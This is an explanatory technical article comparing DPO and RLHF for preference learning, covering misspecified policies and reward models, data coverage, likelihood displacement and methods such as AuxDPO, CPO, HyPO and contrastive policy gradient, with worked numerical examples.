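The labels in this example are unlimited and follow the true reward, the optimisation is exact, and the reference assigns every response a reasonable probability. Tuning β doesn't help, because the counts determine βθ and a different β only rescales θ. The sign of θ depends on how often each pair is compared. With five comparisons of each of the other pairs, θ becomes positive once the first and third responses are compared more than about 18 times.

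RLHF avoids this problem if its reward model has a separate parameter for each response. Both datasets then give rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and reinforcement learning sets θ close to −1. With an accurate reward model and exact optimisation, RLHF can't reduce the average reward below the reference policy's, whatever the policy class. The reference policy's KL penalty is zero, so any policy with a higher J must have at least as high an average reward.

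Gopalan and colleagues prove that this failure is possible, but it is hard to say how often something like it happens in language models. The example needs a lopsided dataset and a policy that can promote the first response only by demoting the second. In networks with billions of weights, responses are tied together much more loosely, and these networks can usually fit the labels of a finite training set. Preference datasets also rarely repeat a pair, so what matters is the number of comparisons of a given kind. A dataset with many comparisons between mediocre and bad answers, and few involving excellent ones, could in principle have the same effect.

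### AuxDPO gives the unexplained reward somewhere to go

AuxDPO keeps DPO's loss but adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. These auxiliary variables account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, and the developer discards them after training. Without restrictions, they could fit all the labels by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing.

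AuxDPO allows only values of δ(x, y) for which the average of δ(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) is zero. This restriction comes from RLHF's objective J, whose gradient at the reference policy is the average of R(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x). Adding such a δ to the reward leaves this gradient unchanged. Near the reference, two rewards that differ by such a δ therefore have the same best policy, even though they predict different labels.

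In the three-response example, the restriction forces δ to be equal for the first two responses. The true reward then splits exactly:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The first part is an implicit reward with βθ = −0.5, and the second is an allowed δ. The sum fits every comparison perfectly, so the counts no longer matter.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO approaches RLHF's best policy as beta grows, because a large beta keeps the policy close to the reference, where the approximation is accurate. At a beta of 1, AuxDPO gives a θ of −0.5, only about half the best value of about −1. At a beta of 10, it gives −0.05, close to the best value of about −0.053. Developers often use betas of 0.1 or less with rewards of order one, which is far from the conditions of the proof.

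The language-model version departs further from the theory. It replaces the restriction with a penalty computed separately for each batch. A batch contains only a handful of gradients, each with billions of entries, so the gradients will normally be linearly independent. Only δ = 0 then satisfies the restriction exactly, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. The implementation avoids this by adding a small term that favours larger δ. The method may work well, but it isn't clear that it works for the reason given in the proof.

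AuxDPO worked well in the published tests. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions and tested on held-out ones, DPO reached 46.6%, IPO 47.2% and AuxDPO 52.0%. They also measured how often three models gave the better of two answers the higher probability. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one.

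In another experiment, which bears more directly on misspecification, Gopalan and colleagues froze parts of the network. AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when they trained only the last block or a small adapter inside it. That fits the theory, since a policy with fewer trainable weights can express fewer rewards. However, none of the language-model experiments included RLHF or a known true reward, so they don't show whether AuxDPO moved the policy towards RLHF's solution. AuxDPO also used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the graphics processors, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

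### Which model is too weak?

The three-response example gives RLHF a perfect reward model, but in practice the reward model is also a limited network, often smaller than the policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give the example of an OpenAI system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. They compare the methods for every combination of adequate and inadequate reward models and policies, assuming infinite Bradley–Terry data and exact optimisation. An adequate reward model can express the true reward, and an adequate policy can express the unrestricted optimum π*. They judge each result by J under the true reward.

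| Reward model | Policy | Which method reaches the higher J? |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | RLHF and DPO tie at the optimum |
| Adequate | Too weak | RLHF wins or ties |
| Too weak | Adequate | DPO wins or ties |
| Too weak | Too weak | They tie if both can express the same rewards, otherwise either can win |

**Only the policy is too weak.** RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best available policy, so no method can beat it. Shi and colleagues show that DPO can do strictly worse, using essentially the same one-parameter family, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. This time the first two responses are equally good and the third is bad.

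In one example, the rewards are 12, 12 and 0, beta is 1 and θ is limited to between −2 and 2. Moving θ away from zero in either direction takes probability from the bad response, but it also favours one good response over the other. J penalises that imbalance only through the KL term. J is highest, at 9.9, when θ is 2 or −2, where the bad response has a probability of 12% and one good response has 87%. DPO, however, has to predict that the two good responses tie. Its loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the bad response still has a probability of one third and J is only 8.

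(Strictly speaking, J is also flat at θ = 0, so a noiseless policy gradient that started there would never leave. But J is at a minimum there, and any sampling noise would push the policy away.)

Online DPO draws new pairs from the current policy during training and obtains labels for them. Shi and colleagues show numerically that it still converges to the same poor solution as ordinary DPO in this example, even with PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to bring the DPO gradient close to that of J.

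The reason is easiest to see at θ = 2. For two responses sampled from the policy, the gradient of J depends on the true reward gap minus the implicit one. A good response and the bad one have a true gap of 12. For the good response that the policy favours, the implicit gap is 2, so the difference of 10 pushes θ up. The two good responses have a true gap of 0 and an implicit gap of 4, so the difference of −4 pushes θ down. Weighted by how often the policy samples each pair, the upward push is much larger than the downward one.

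Online DPO uses differences between win probabilities, σ(true gap) − σ(implicit gap). PILAF compensates for the shape of the logistic curve by sampling pairs more often where the curve is flat, in effect dividing each difference by the curve's slope at the implicit gap. This works well when the true and implicit gaps are close. Here it shrinks the push of 10 to about 1.1, because gaps of 12 and 2 both mean a likely win, and turns the push of −4 into about −27. The net push now points back towards θ = 0. New data can't correct this, since the distortion comes from the logistic loss.

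In this example, the uniform policy is also RLHF's best policy when the reward for a good response is at most three times beta. The methods differ only above that threshold. With a beta of 0.1, the threshold is 0.3, so rewards of around 1 are well above it.

**Only the reward model is too weak.** Shi and colleagues reverse the example by making the policy unrestricted and forcing the reward model to give the third response the average of the other two scores. The reward model can't express rewards of 12, 12 and 0, and its best fit gives all three responses the same score. Reinforcement learning with these equal scores leaves the policy at the reference, where J is 8. DPO recovers the unrestricted optimum, where J is 11.6.

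This advantage disappears if a program computes the reward, because then only the policy can be too weak. In that case, reinforcement learning with exact optimisation is never worse than DPO on J.

**Both models are too weak.** If the reward model can express exactly the rewards that the policy can express implicitly, RLHF and DPO fit the same set of rewards to the same labels, so they learn the same reward. DPO's policy is already optimal for that reward, so reinforcement learning returns the same policy. Online DPO can beat both because it fits the reward mainly on responses that the current policy produces.

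If the two sets of rewards differ, neither RLHF nor DPO is better in general. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and a beta of 0.1, the reward model wrongly scores one good response above the other. This mistake helps RLHF because it breaks the tie that keeps DPO at the uniform policy, and RLHF scores 0.73 on J to DPO's 0.67. In another example, a more flexible reward model learns rewards of 2, 2 and 0 when the true ones are 1, 1 and 0. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy too far from the reference, and DPO does better.

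Shi and colleagues also tried these combinations on GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, using a separate harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They then compared RLHF with online DPO, running each experiment three times. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak. Online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak and when both were, and they attribute the latter result to a particularly poor reward model. When neither was weak, RLHF pulled ahead as they multiplied the rewards by larger constants, which is consistent with the distortion described above.

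These results match the theory, but the test doesn't fully isolate the effect the theory predicts. Freezing layers makes a network harder to train as well as less expressive, and in the runs with a strong reward model, RLHF used the true reward itself.

### A reward for the whole response becomes a value for every token

Shi and colleagues also give a reason to expect a policy to be weaker than a reward model of the same size. The reward model outputs one number after reading the finished response, while a language model has to spread the same information over a sequence of choices, each made before the rest of the response exists.

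Using a result from earlier work by Rafailov and colleagues, they write the optimal policy one token at a time. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the optimal probability of the next token is

π*(next token) ∝ π_ref(next token) exp(q*(next token)/β)

For the token that ends the response, q* is simply the reward R(x, y). For any earlier token, it depends on the tokens that could follow:

q*(token) = β log E[exp(q*(following token)/β)]

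The expectation is over the reference policy's choice of the following token, so each value depends on the values one step later, and so on to the end of the response. Each value is a kind of average over possible continuations, with extra weight on the good ones.

Suppose a model is writing a program, the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and beta is 0.5. It can begin with either of two approaches. The reference policy would complete the first correctly 10% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Their values are

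0.5 log(0.1 e² + 0.9) = 0.25 and 0.5 log(0.5 e² + 0.5) = 0.72

so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the second approach by about 2.6 at the very first token. To get this right, the network has to estimate how likely the reference is to finish each approach successfully. A reward model only has to judge the completed program. If a developer switched to a reference policy that completed the first approach 30% of the time, the reward would be the same, but the policy's target would change.

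This seems a good reason to think policies are harder to fit than reward models, though it isn't a proof about any particular network. Judging a finished program can also be difficult, especially without running it. RLHF can't avoid the recursion either, because it also has to produce a policy. But in RLHF a separate model learns the reward, and reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy the network can manage. In DPO, the policy is the reward estimate, so a policy that can't express q* distorts the fit to the labels. The recursion also affects how much data each method needs, as the next section discusses.

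### Lower beta is not a general cure

An earlier comparison, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), reached a more favourable conclusion about DPO. It studies log-linear policies, whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a linear score, and rewards that are linear in fixed features. (The one-parameter family above is log-linear.) The paper measures success by expected reward, without the KL penalty.

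When no linear function matches the true reward, Nika and colleagues' bound on RLHF's shortfall contains a constant for the error of the best linear fit, which more data doesn't remove. The corresponding term for DPO is β KL(π_θ ‖ π*), where π_θ is the best log-linear policy for J. They conclude that a developer can control this term by choosing a suitable β, which in their analysis shrinks as the dataset grows.

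Lowering beta works if the divergence stays bounded, but the divergence may grow without bound. The identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*) means that DPO's extra term equals the best log-linear policy's shortfall from the optimum on J. Suppose the third response in the one-parameter family has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. No θ gives the third response a probability above one third, while its probability under π* approaches one as beta falls. The divergence then grows in proportion to 1/β, and the extra term approaches two thirds instead of zero, because lowering beta reduces the penalty for leaving the reference but doesn't expand the set of policies the network can express.

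### When the optimum itself prefers the worse response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods can disagree for a different reason, which would apply even to an unrestricted policy. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if RLHF's optimal policy gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one.

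Let δ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The formula for the optimal policy gives

δ* = δ_ref + (reward gap)/β

where δ* belongs to the optimal policy and δ_ref to the reference. According to Yang and colleagues, the equivalence holds if and only if δ* is positive for every pair.

With a reward gap of 1, a beta of 0.5 and a δ_ref of −3, δ* is −3 + 2 = −1, which violates the condition. If these are the only two responses, the reference gives the preferred one a probability of 4.7%, and the optimal policy raises it to 26.9%. The worse response remains more likely because a larger change would increase the KL penalty by more than it increased the expected reward. J is 0.13 at the optimum, and it would fall to 0.07 if the policy gave both responses equal probability.

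DPO finds the same policy as RLHF. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose the better response σ(1) = 73% of the time, so DPO's expected loss is lowest when β(δ − δ_ref) = 1, which gives δ = −1. The identity behind DPO involves only the difference between δ* and δ_ref, so the sign of δ* doesn't matter. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the substitution holds whatever the sign, but maintain that the two objectives differ.

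However, the two halves of their proof use different labels. To show that the methods agree when the condition holds, they use Bradley–Terry probabilities, under which the weaker response sometimes wins. To show that the methods disagree when it fails, they count only labels that favour the better response. With these one-way labels, DPO's δ grows without limit, as in the previous section, but this also happens when the condition holds. For example, with δ_ref = +3, RLHF's optimum is δ* = 5, while DPO with one-way labels still sends δ to infinity. So for an unrestricted policy, the methods agree under Bradley–Terry labels and disagree under one-way labels, whether or not the condition holds.

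So the theorem is wrong as an "if and only if" statement about DPO and RLHF. Yang and colleagues do show, as Wills and colleagues also do, that the rejected response can stay more probable than the preferred one even as DPO's loss falls. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rejected response can also be more probable at RLHF's optimum.

It also seems to be common. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition when Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the reference and beta was 0.1. The values of δ_ref had a standard deviation of about 47, while the correction from the reward (the reward gap divided by beta) averaged only 0.20. This implies an average reward gap of 0.02, which would make Bradley–Terry labels almost random, so the rewards probably weren't on the Bradley–Terry scale. But even a gap of 1 would give a correction of only 10, which is still small compared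 with the spread in δ_ref.

Even a good reference model can produce a spread this large. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so longer responses are usually less probable. At an average of −0.5 per token, 100 extra tokens lower the log-probability by 50. A good detailed answer can therefore easily be less probable than a poor short one.

Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds a constant γ times the average δ over the dataset to RLHF's objective. This directly rewards the policy for favouring the labelled winners. From the new objective they derive DPO's loss with a margin subtracted:

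L_CPO = −log σ(β(δ − δ_ref) − m), where m = γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x))

When a pair has a positive margin m, the implicit reward gap has to be larger before the loss becomes small. In the exact derivation, m contains the optimal policy's probabilities. CPO uses the reference policy's probabilities instead, so that the developer can compute m before training.

The formula is hard to apply literally to language models. If a response has a log-probability of −100 under the reference, its inverse probability is about 10⁴³. A margin that large would give every pair the maximum gradient weight, so DPO would no longer make smaller updates on pairs it already fits. A practical implementation presumably uses a rescaled probability, such as a per-token average. The proof that the substitution is accurate also requires γ to be smaller than beta times the lowest reference probability in the dataset,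 but the experiments used a γ of 0.25.

CPO nevertheless scored higher than DPO and SimPO in tests. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences derived from UltraFeedback and evaluated it on two chatbot benchmarks judged by another language model. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO's length-corrected win rate was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO, a variant without a reference policy. On Arena-Hard, the win rates were 32.6% for CPO, 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO, with 90% confidence intervals of roughly two points either way.

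The differences were larger when they deliberately worsened the reference. They fine-tuned it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained with DPO or CPO on the rest. The share of pairs that violated their condition rose from 53% to 60% across the three settings. DPO's length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, while CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. In a separate comparison using the ordinary reference, CPO also beat a simpler fix that replaces negative values of δ_ref with zero, by 34.0% to 23.9%.

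This is decent evidence that a margin helps when the reference is poor, at least for one model and one type of data. It is only weak evidence on whether CPO optimises a given reward more accurately, because Yang and colleagues didn't compare CPO with RLHF or measure J. CPO is designed to optimise a different objective. In the two-response example, making the better response the more likely one reduces J, because the KL penalty outweighs the extra reward. A developer who wants the better response to be more likely can keep the form of the objective and lower beta below one third.

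## Proofs about finite data and responses missing from the data

The previous section covered cases where DPO can fail even with unlimited labels for every pair of responses. A real preference dataset often contains only two responses to each prompt, and DPO's loss doesn't measure how training on those two changes the probabilities of all the others.

### A response that nobody compared

In the earlier example, the three responses have rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, beta is 0.5 and the reference is uniform. If annotators compare only the first two responses and provide unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, DPO's loss is lowest when the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second. The third response's probability doesn't appear in the loss, so the policies (0.71, 0.26, 0.04) and (0.07, 0.03, 0.90) both minimise it. The first policy is the optimum, with a J of 2.125. The second has a J of 0.78, below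 the untrained reference's 1.83.

The minimiser that training reaches depends on the network and the optimiser. If the policy has one free logit (a score that the softmax function turns into a probability) for each response, plain gradient descent never changes the third logit. Training ends at the policy (0.51, 0.19, 0.31), where J is 1.91. RLHF does no better here, because a reward model with one free score per response, starting from zero, learns scores of 0.25, −0.25 and 0, and the best policy for those scores is exactly the same.

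Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a more alarming example. The reference policy gives two responses a probability of one half each and a third response a probability of zero. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. If the trained policy gives these two responses probabilities a and b, DPO's loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is lowest whenever b is zero, so the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises the loss, even though it puts 90% of its probability on the third response, which isn't in the dataset. RLHF can't return this policy, because its optimum gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference. Xu and colleagues conclude that every policy RLHF can find also minimises DPO's loss, but that some policies that minimise DPO's loss can't be found by RLHF.

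The second half of that conclusion depends on the reference giving the third response a probability of exactly zero, which a language model's softmax never produces. With any higher probability, RLHF can return the same bad policy, because a reward model can score the third response highly without changing its training loss. If the reference probability is one in a million and beta is 0.1, the third response gets 90% of the probability when its score is only 1.5 above the first response's.

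Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that appeared in no comparison from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some such responses, but PPO, with its KL penalty, still found the optimal policy.

### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the counterexample lets DPO make arbitrarily large errors and uses one-way labels, which imply an infinite reward gap. They prove a difference between the methods without either assumption, using coverage, which measures how well the responses in a dataset represent those a policy might produce.

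The proofs assume that the dataset's responses come from the reference policy. Global coverage then means that some constant C satisfies π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every possible policy and response, so the reference must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage requires this bound on the ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

Suppose DPO's implicit reward, after correcting for the normalising constant, is only 0.01 too low on every response the reference can produce. With beta at 0.1, this multiplies the probability of each of those responses by e^(−0.1), and the remaining 9.5% of the probability must go to responses outside the data. If the reference gives them zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove that this can happen to DPO whenever global coverage fails, and prove a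 similar result for IPO. With a real language model, the KL penalty is finite but can still be large. If the 9.5% went to a string of gibberish with a log-probability of −1,000 under the reference, the penalty would be about 9.5.

RLHF samples from the policy during training, so the KL penalty applies to the responses the policy generates. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, the KL divergence of RLHF's optimal policy from the reference is at most 2R′/β, because otherwise the reference would do better on the learned objective. Local coverage is therefore enough for RLHF. Song and colleagues bound the shortfall in J, up to a constant factor, by C times the root-mean-square error of the reward, using the local C for RLHF and the global C for DPO.

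The two values of C can be very different. With 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, at least one has a reference probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ or less, so the global C is at least 10⁵⁰⁰. For scores between −1 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, RLHF's optimal policy can make a response at most e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely as the reference does. This is far smaller than 10⁵⁰⁰, but an error bound multiplied by 485 million still guarantees very little. RLHF also loses its guarantee if the reward model can give missing responses unlimited scores, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

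In principle, a learner can succeed with less coverage. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents an algorithm that competes with any target policy the data cover, even if they cover little else. It does this by assuming the worst about rewards that the data leave uncertain, an approach called pessimism. Song and colleagues consider the algorithm computationally intractable for language models.

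Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps DPO's loss but adds a penalty on the current policy's KL divergence from the reference, estimated from unlabelled responses sampled from the current policy. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. It still did worse than published PPO results, so uncontrolled divergence is probably only part of DPO's disadvantage.

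### Shared features can fill the gap

A network can sometimes infer the reward of a missing response from similar ones. Song and colleagues give an example where three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and both the rewards and the policy's logits are linear in these features. Suppose the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights the other way round, which would make the third response the worst.) Comparing the first two responses gives a reward gap of 4.5. The third response lies equally far beyond the second in the same direction, so its reward must be another 4.5 higher. DPO and RLHF both correctly move probability from the two compared responses to the third.

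This also worked in a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. Both methods raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. In another simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the half that was never compared, although the data contained no evidence that those responses were good.

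It isn't clear why that happened. With one free logit per response and a uniform reference, plain gradient descent raises one compared logit by as much as it lowers another. This can only increase the total weight of the compared responses, so the uncompared ones should lose probability. A different optimiser, starting point or parametrisation might explain the result.

### When the preferred response loses probability

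In Song and colleagues' example, the preferred response loses probability to a better one. A preferred response can also lose probability to a worse one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for training that reduces the loss while the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls.

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" shows that DPO can make a preferred answer less likely even when training uses a single prompt and one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a short round of supervised training on the preferred answers, ten separate runs each applied DPO to a different, randomly chosen prompt. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3% on average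 at its lowest point. This was harmless, since the probability went to variants such as "yes". But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and the tokens that gained included "Yes".

This happens because a language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of the token's own vector with a hidden vector that summarises the text so far. To raise the logit of "No" relative to "Never", training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The logit of any other token whose vector points that way also rises.

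In a simplified example, suppose one direction measures negativity, and "Never", "No" and "Yes" have values of 3, 2 and −2 along it. "No" minus "Never" is −1, so a step of size one changes the three logits by −3, −2 and +2. Probabilities of 5%, 85% and 10% then become 0.3%, 13% and 86%. The loss has improved because "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

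Razin and colleagues extend the analysis to longer responses with a similarity score called CHES. For each preference pair, they add up the hidden vectors along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Pairs with high scores contribute most to the displacement. In a more realistic test, they used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses.

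The analysis covers any convex loss that depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. That includes IPO, which also showed likelihood displacement in the paper's one-token experiments, and REBEL, which fits differences between numerical rewards. Replacing rankings with scores therefore doesn't prevent likelihood displacement.

### Restoring a missing part of the loss

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem to the loss itself. Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves DPO's loss unchanged, which they call likelihood underdetermination. To repair it, they split the loss in two. For a pair whose first response wins with probability p, and whose implicit rewards differ by d, the expected DPO loss is

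−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) = −(p − ½)d − ½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

The first term on the right contains the labels and pushes winners up and losers down. The remaining term doesn't depend on the labels. It is smallest when d is zero, so it penalises changing the odds between two responses from their value under the reference.

This penalty needs no labels, so a developer can apply it to any pair of responses, but DPO applies it only to labelled pairs. Guo and colleagues prove that applying it to all pairs removes the underdetermination, provided an optimum exists. Every unlabelled response then has the same ratio π/π_ref. Labelled responses have a higher ratio if they win more than half the time on average, and a lower one if they win less than half.

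Nobody can enumerate all pairs, so the paper's practical method, PRO, treats all unlabelled responses as one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which takes almost no computation. For long texts, this probability is very close to one under both the policy and the reference, so the hyper response has an implicit reward of about zero. In effect, PRO pulls the probability of each labelled response towards its reference value.

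This gives missing responses a sensible default, but the default doesn't reflect their quality. In the example with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, the third response would get a ratio between those of the other two, although it is worse than both. The default also hinders the useful generalisation in Song and colleagues' example, where the best response is missing and both compared responses should lose probability.

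### Curvature and what a fixed dataset can guarantee

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, derive a guarantee that covers DPO, IPO and several related losses. They compare the trained policy π with a benchmark π⋆ that minimises the expected loss on every pair at once, and they assume that the network can express π⋆. If the trained policy's expected loss is within ε of the benchmark's, then

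KL(π⋆ ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + ½e^R Cε/c

More data should reduce ε. C is again a coverage constant, but here it only has to limit how much larger the squared error can be on responses from π⋆ than on the dataset. R is an upper limit on the size of the log-probability gap h, and c is the loss's curvature near its minimum. When the curvature is high, a policy can have a loss close to the minimum only if its gaps are close to the correct ones. The logistic loss is almost flat at large gaps, so a policy's loss can be close to the minimum while its gaps are far from correct. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere.

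Agarwal and colleagues measured these quantities in a 770-million-parameter model trained on preferences between Reddit summaries. At the end of training, the average gap was about 73 with DPO and 4.7 with IPO, and the curvature was 0.00066 with DPO and 2.0 with IPO. If the average gap stands in for R, the factor e^R is around 10³² for DPO and 110 for IPO, so DPO's guarantee is useless here. A Gemini model judged the summaries and found that DPO's improved for about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO's stayed good. Both losses lowered the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, but DPO lowered them much further.

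However, the benchmark π⋆ isn't always the policy that a developer wants. For DPO with Bradley–Terry labels, π⋆ is the optimum of J. For IPO, this is true only if win probabilities rise linearly with the reward difference, which is less realistic. IPO therefore has a better guarantee of reaching its π⋆, but that policy usually differs slightly from the optimum of J.

The bound by Agarwal and colleagues also uses KL(π* ‖ π), whereas the shortfall in J is β KL(π ‖ π*). If a policy puts 9.5% of its probability on responses that have zero probability under the reference, KL(π* ‖ π) is only 0.1, but KL(π ‖ π*) is infinite. A policy can therefore be close to the benchmark by their measure and still have a very low J.

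### A sparse reward that DPO has to learn the long way

Even with good coverage, DPO may need more comparisons than a reward model. Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token responses. The reward is linear in d features of the first token, plus a simple term for the second, and only k of the d weights are nonzero. A reward model can exploit this sparsity with a penalty that favours zero weights. A policy's weights for the first token must also include the value of what may follow. In this construction, that adds a vector with many nonzero entries, so the weights the policy must learn are no longer sparse.

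Both error bounds use the same measure, the mean squared error in the reward difference over the n training pairs:

(1/n) Σ [(R(y_w) − R(y_l)) − (R̂(y_w) − R̂(y_l))]²

R̂ is the explicit reward model in RLHF and the implicit reward in DPO. Shi and colleagues prove that the reward model's error is at most of order √(k log d/n), while DPO's worst-case error is at least of order d/n. Ignoring constants, with d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 100,000, these bounds are about 0.03 for the reward model and 0.1 for DPO.

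The bounds favour reward learning when n is below d²/(k log d), or about 1.09 million comparisons here. The proof also assumes that n is at least of order d, so the advantage runs from roughly 10,000 comparisons to a million. Above that range, d/n is the smaller number, but DPO isn't necessarily better, because a reward model without the sparsity penalty has an error of at most order d/n and so can match DPO's lower bound.

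The separation is weaker for the quality of the final policy. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF's shortfall in J is at most the fourth root of (k log d)/n and that DPO's is at least d/n, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. If those factors are ignored, the shortfall in the example is at most 0.17 for RLHF and at least 0.1 for DPO, which doesn't show that either is better. With the factors still ignored, the bounds guarantee an advantage for RLHF only below about 48,000 comparisons.

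It is also unclear how fundamental the lower bound is. Shi and colleagues state it for any way of fitting the DPO model, but their proof treats the dense vector as unknown. In their construction, one can calculate that vector from the features and the reference policy, which are both available to DPO. DPO would then seem able to exploit the sparsity too, by penalising distance from that vector instead of from zero. Ordinary DPO doesn't do this, so the result may still describe a real disadvantage. When Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, explicit reward models did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

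### What scores would change

Suppose a program scores every response in the dataset, and training fits h to (R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))/β by least squares. The target is then finite and the loss has the same curvature at every gap, so the flat tail of the logistic loss is no longer a problem. The d/n error in Shi and colleagues' example would also disappear, because it comes from noise in the comparisons. With exact scores, d independent pairs are enough to determine all d weights. Both limits therefore come from ranked data and the losses used to fit it.

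Poor coverage affects any fixed dataset, whether or not its responses have scores. Scores of 2.5 and 2 for two responses give no information about a third, unless the network can infer it from shared features. Even a response's exact score doesn't determine its optimal probability, because the normalising constant Z also includes every response missing from the dataset. In the three-response example, the first response should have a probability of 71% if the third has a reward of 1, but only 5% if the third has a reward of 4. To find out which is right, someone must generate the third response and run the scoring program on it.

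## Contrastive policy gradient: a loss for arbitrary scores on a fixed dataset

DPO and IPO reduce a pair of scores to a winner and a loser, which discards most of the information when a developer has exact scores for every response. Contrastive policy gradient (CoPG), which Flet-Berliac and colleagues posted in June 2024, keeps that information. In the line of work from DPO through IPO, it is the first full answer to whether a direct method can optimise an arbitrary sequence-level reward. CoPG trains on pairs of scored responses to the same prompt. The responses can come from people, other models or old versions of the policy, and the scores can come from a reward model or unit tests. Training requires no new responses, no value network and no knowledge of how likely the original source was to write each response.

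A short proof shows that CoPG can optimise arbitrary sequence-level rewards when the policy is unrestricted and the data cover every response. This guarantee does not hold for a limited policy trained on a fixed dataset, where CoPG can fail in much the same way as DPO.

### The loss and its gradient

For two responses y and y′ to a prompt x, let ΔR be the difference in their scores, R(x, y) − R(x, y′). As before, h is how much training has increased the log-probability of y relative to that of y′.

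CoPG's loss for the pair, which training maximises despite the name, can be written as

L_CoPG = ΔR h − (β/2)h²

The first term favours raising the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other, in proportion to the difference in their scores. The second term penalises any change in these odds from their value under the reference. It grows with the square of h, so it eventually outweighs the first term.

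The gradient is

∇L_CoPG = (ΔR − βh) [∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y′|x)]

DPO's gradient multiplies the same bracket by a factor that never changes sign, so training on a pair whose label is always the same keeps pushing the probabilities of its two responses apart. CoPG's factor reaches zero when βh equals ΔR and changes sign beyond that point, which pulls the probabilities back together.

Completing the square shows what the loss does:

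L_CoPG = ΔR²/(2β) − (1/(2β))(ΔR − βh)²

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the loss is the same as minimising (ΔR − βh)². Since βh is the difference between the two implicit rewards, CoPG fits this difference to the actual reward difference by least squares.

For the two responses in the earlier example, with rewards of 2.5 and 1 and beta at 0.5, the factor is 1.5 at the start of training, when h is zero. It falls to 1 when h reaches 1 and to zero when h reaches 3. At that point the better response is about 20 times as likely as the worse one, the same ratio as under the optimal policy. If a large step takes h to 4, the factor becomes −0.5 and the next step moves h back towards 3.

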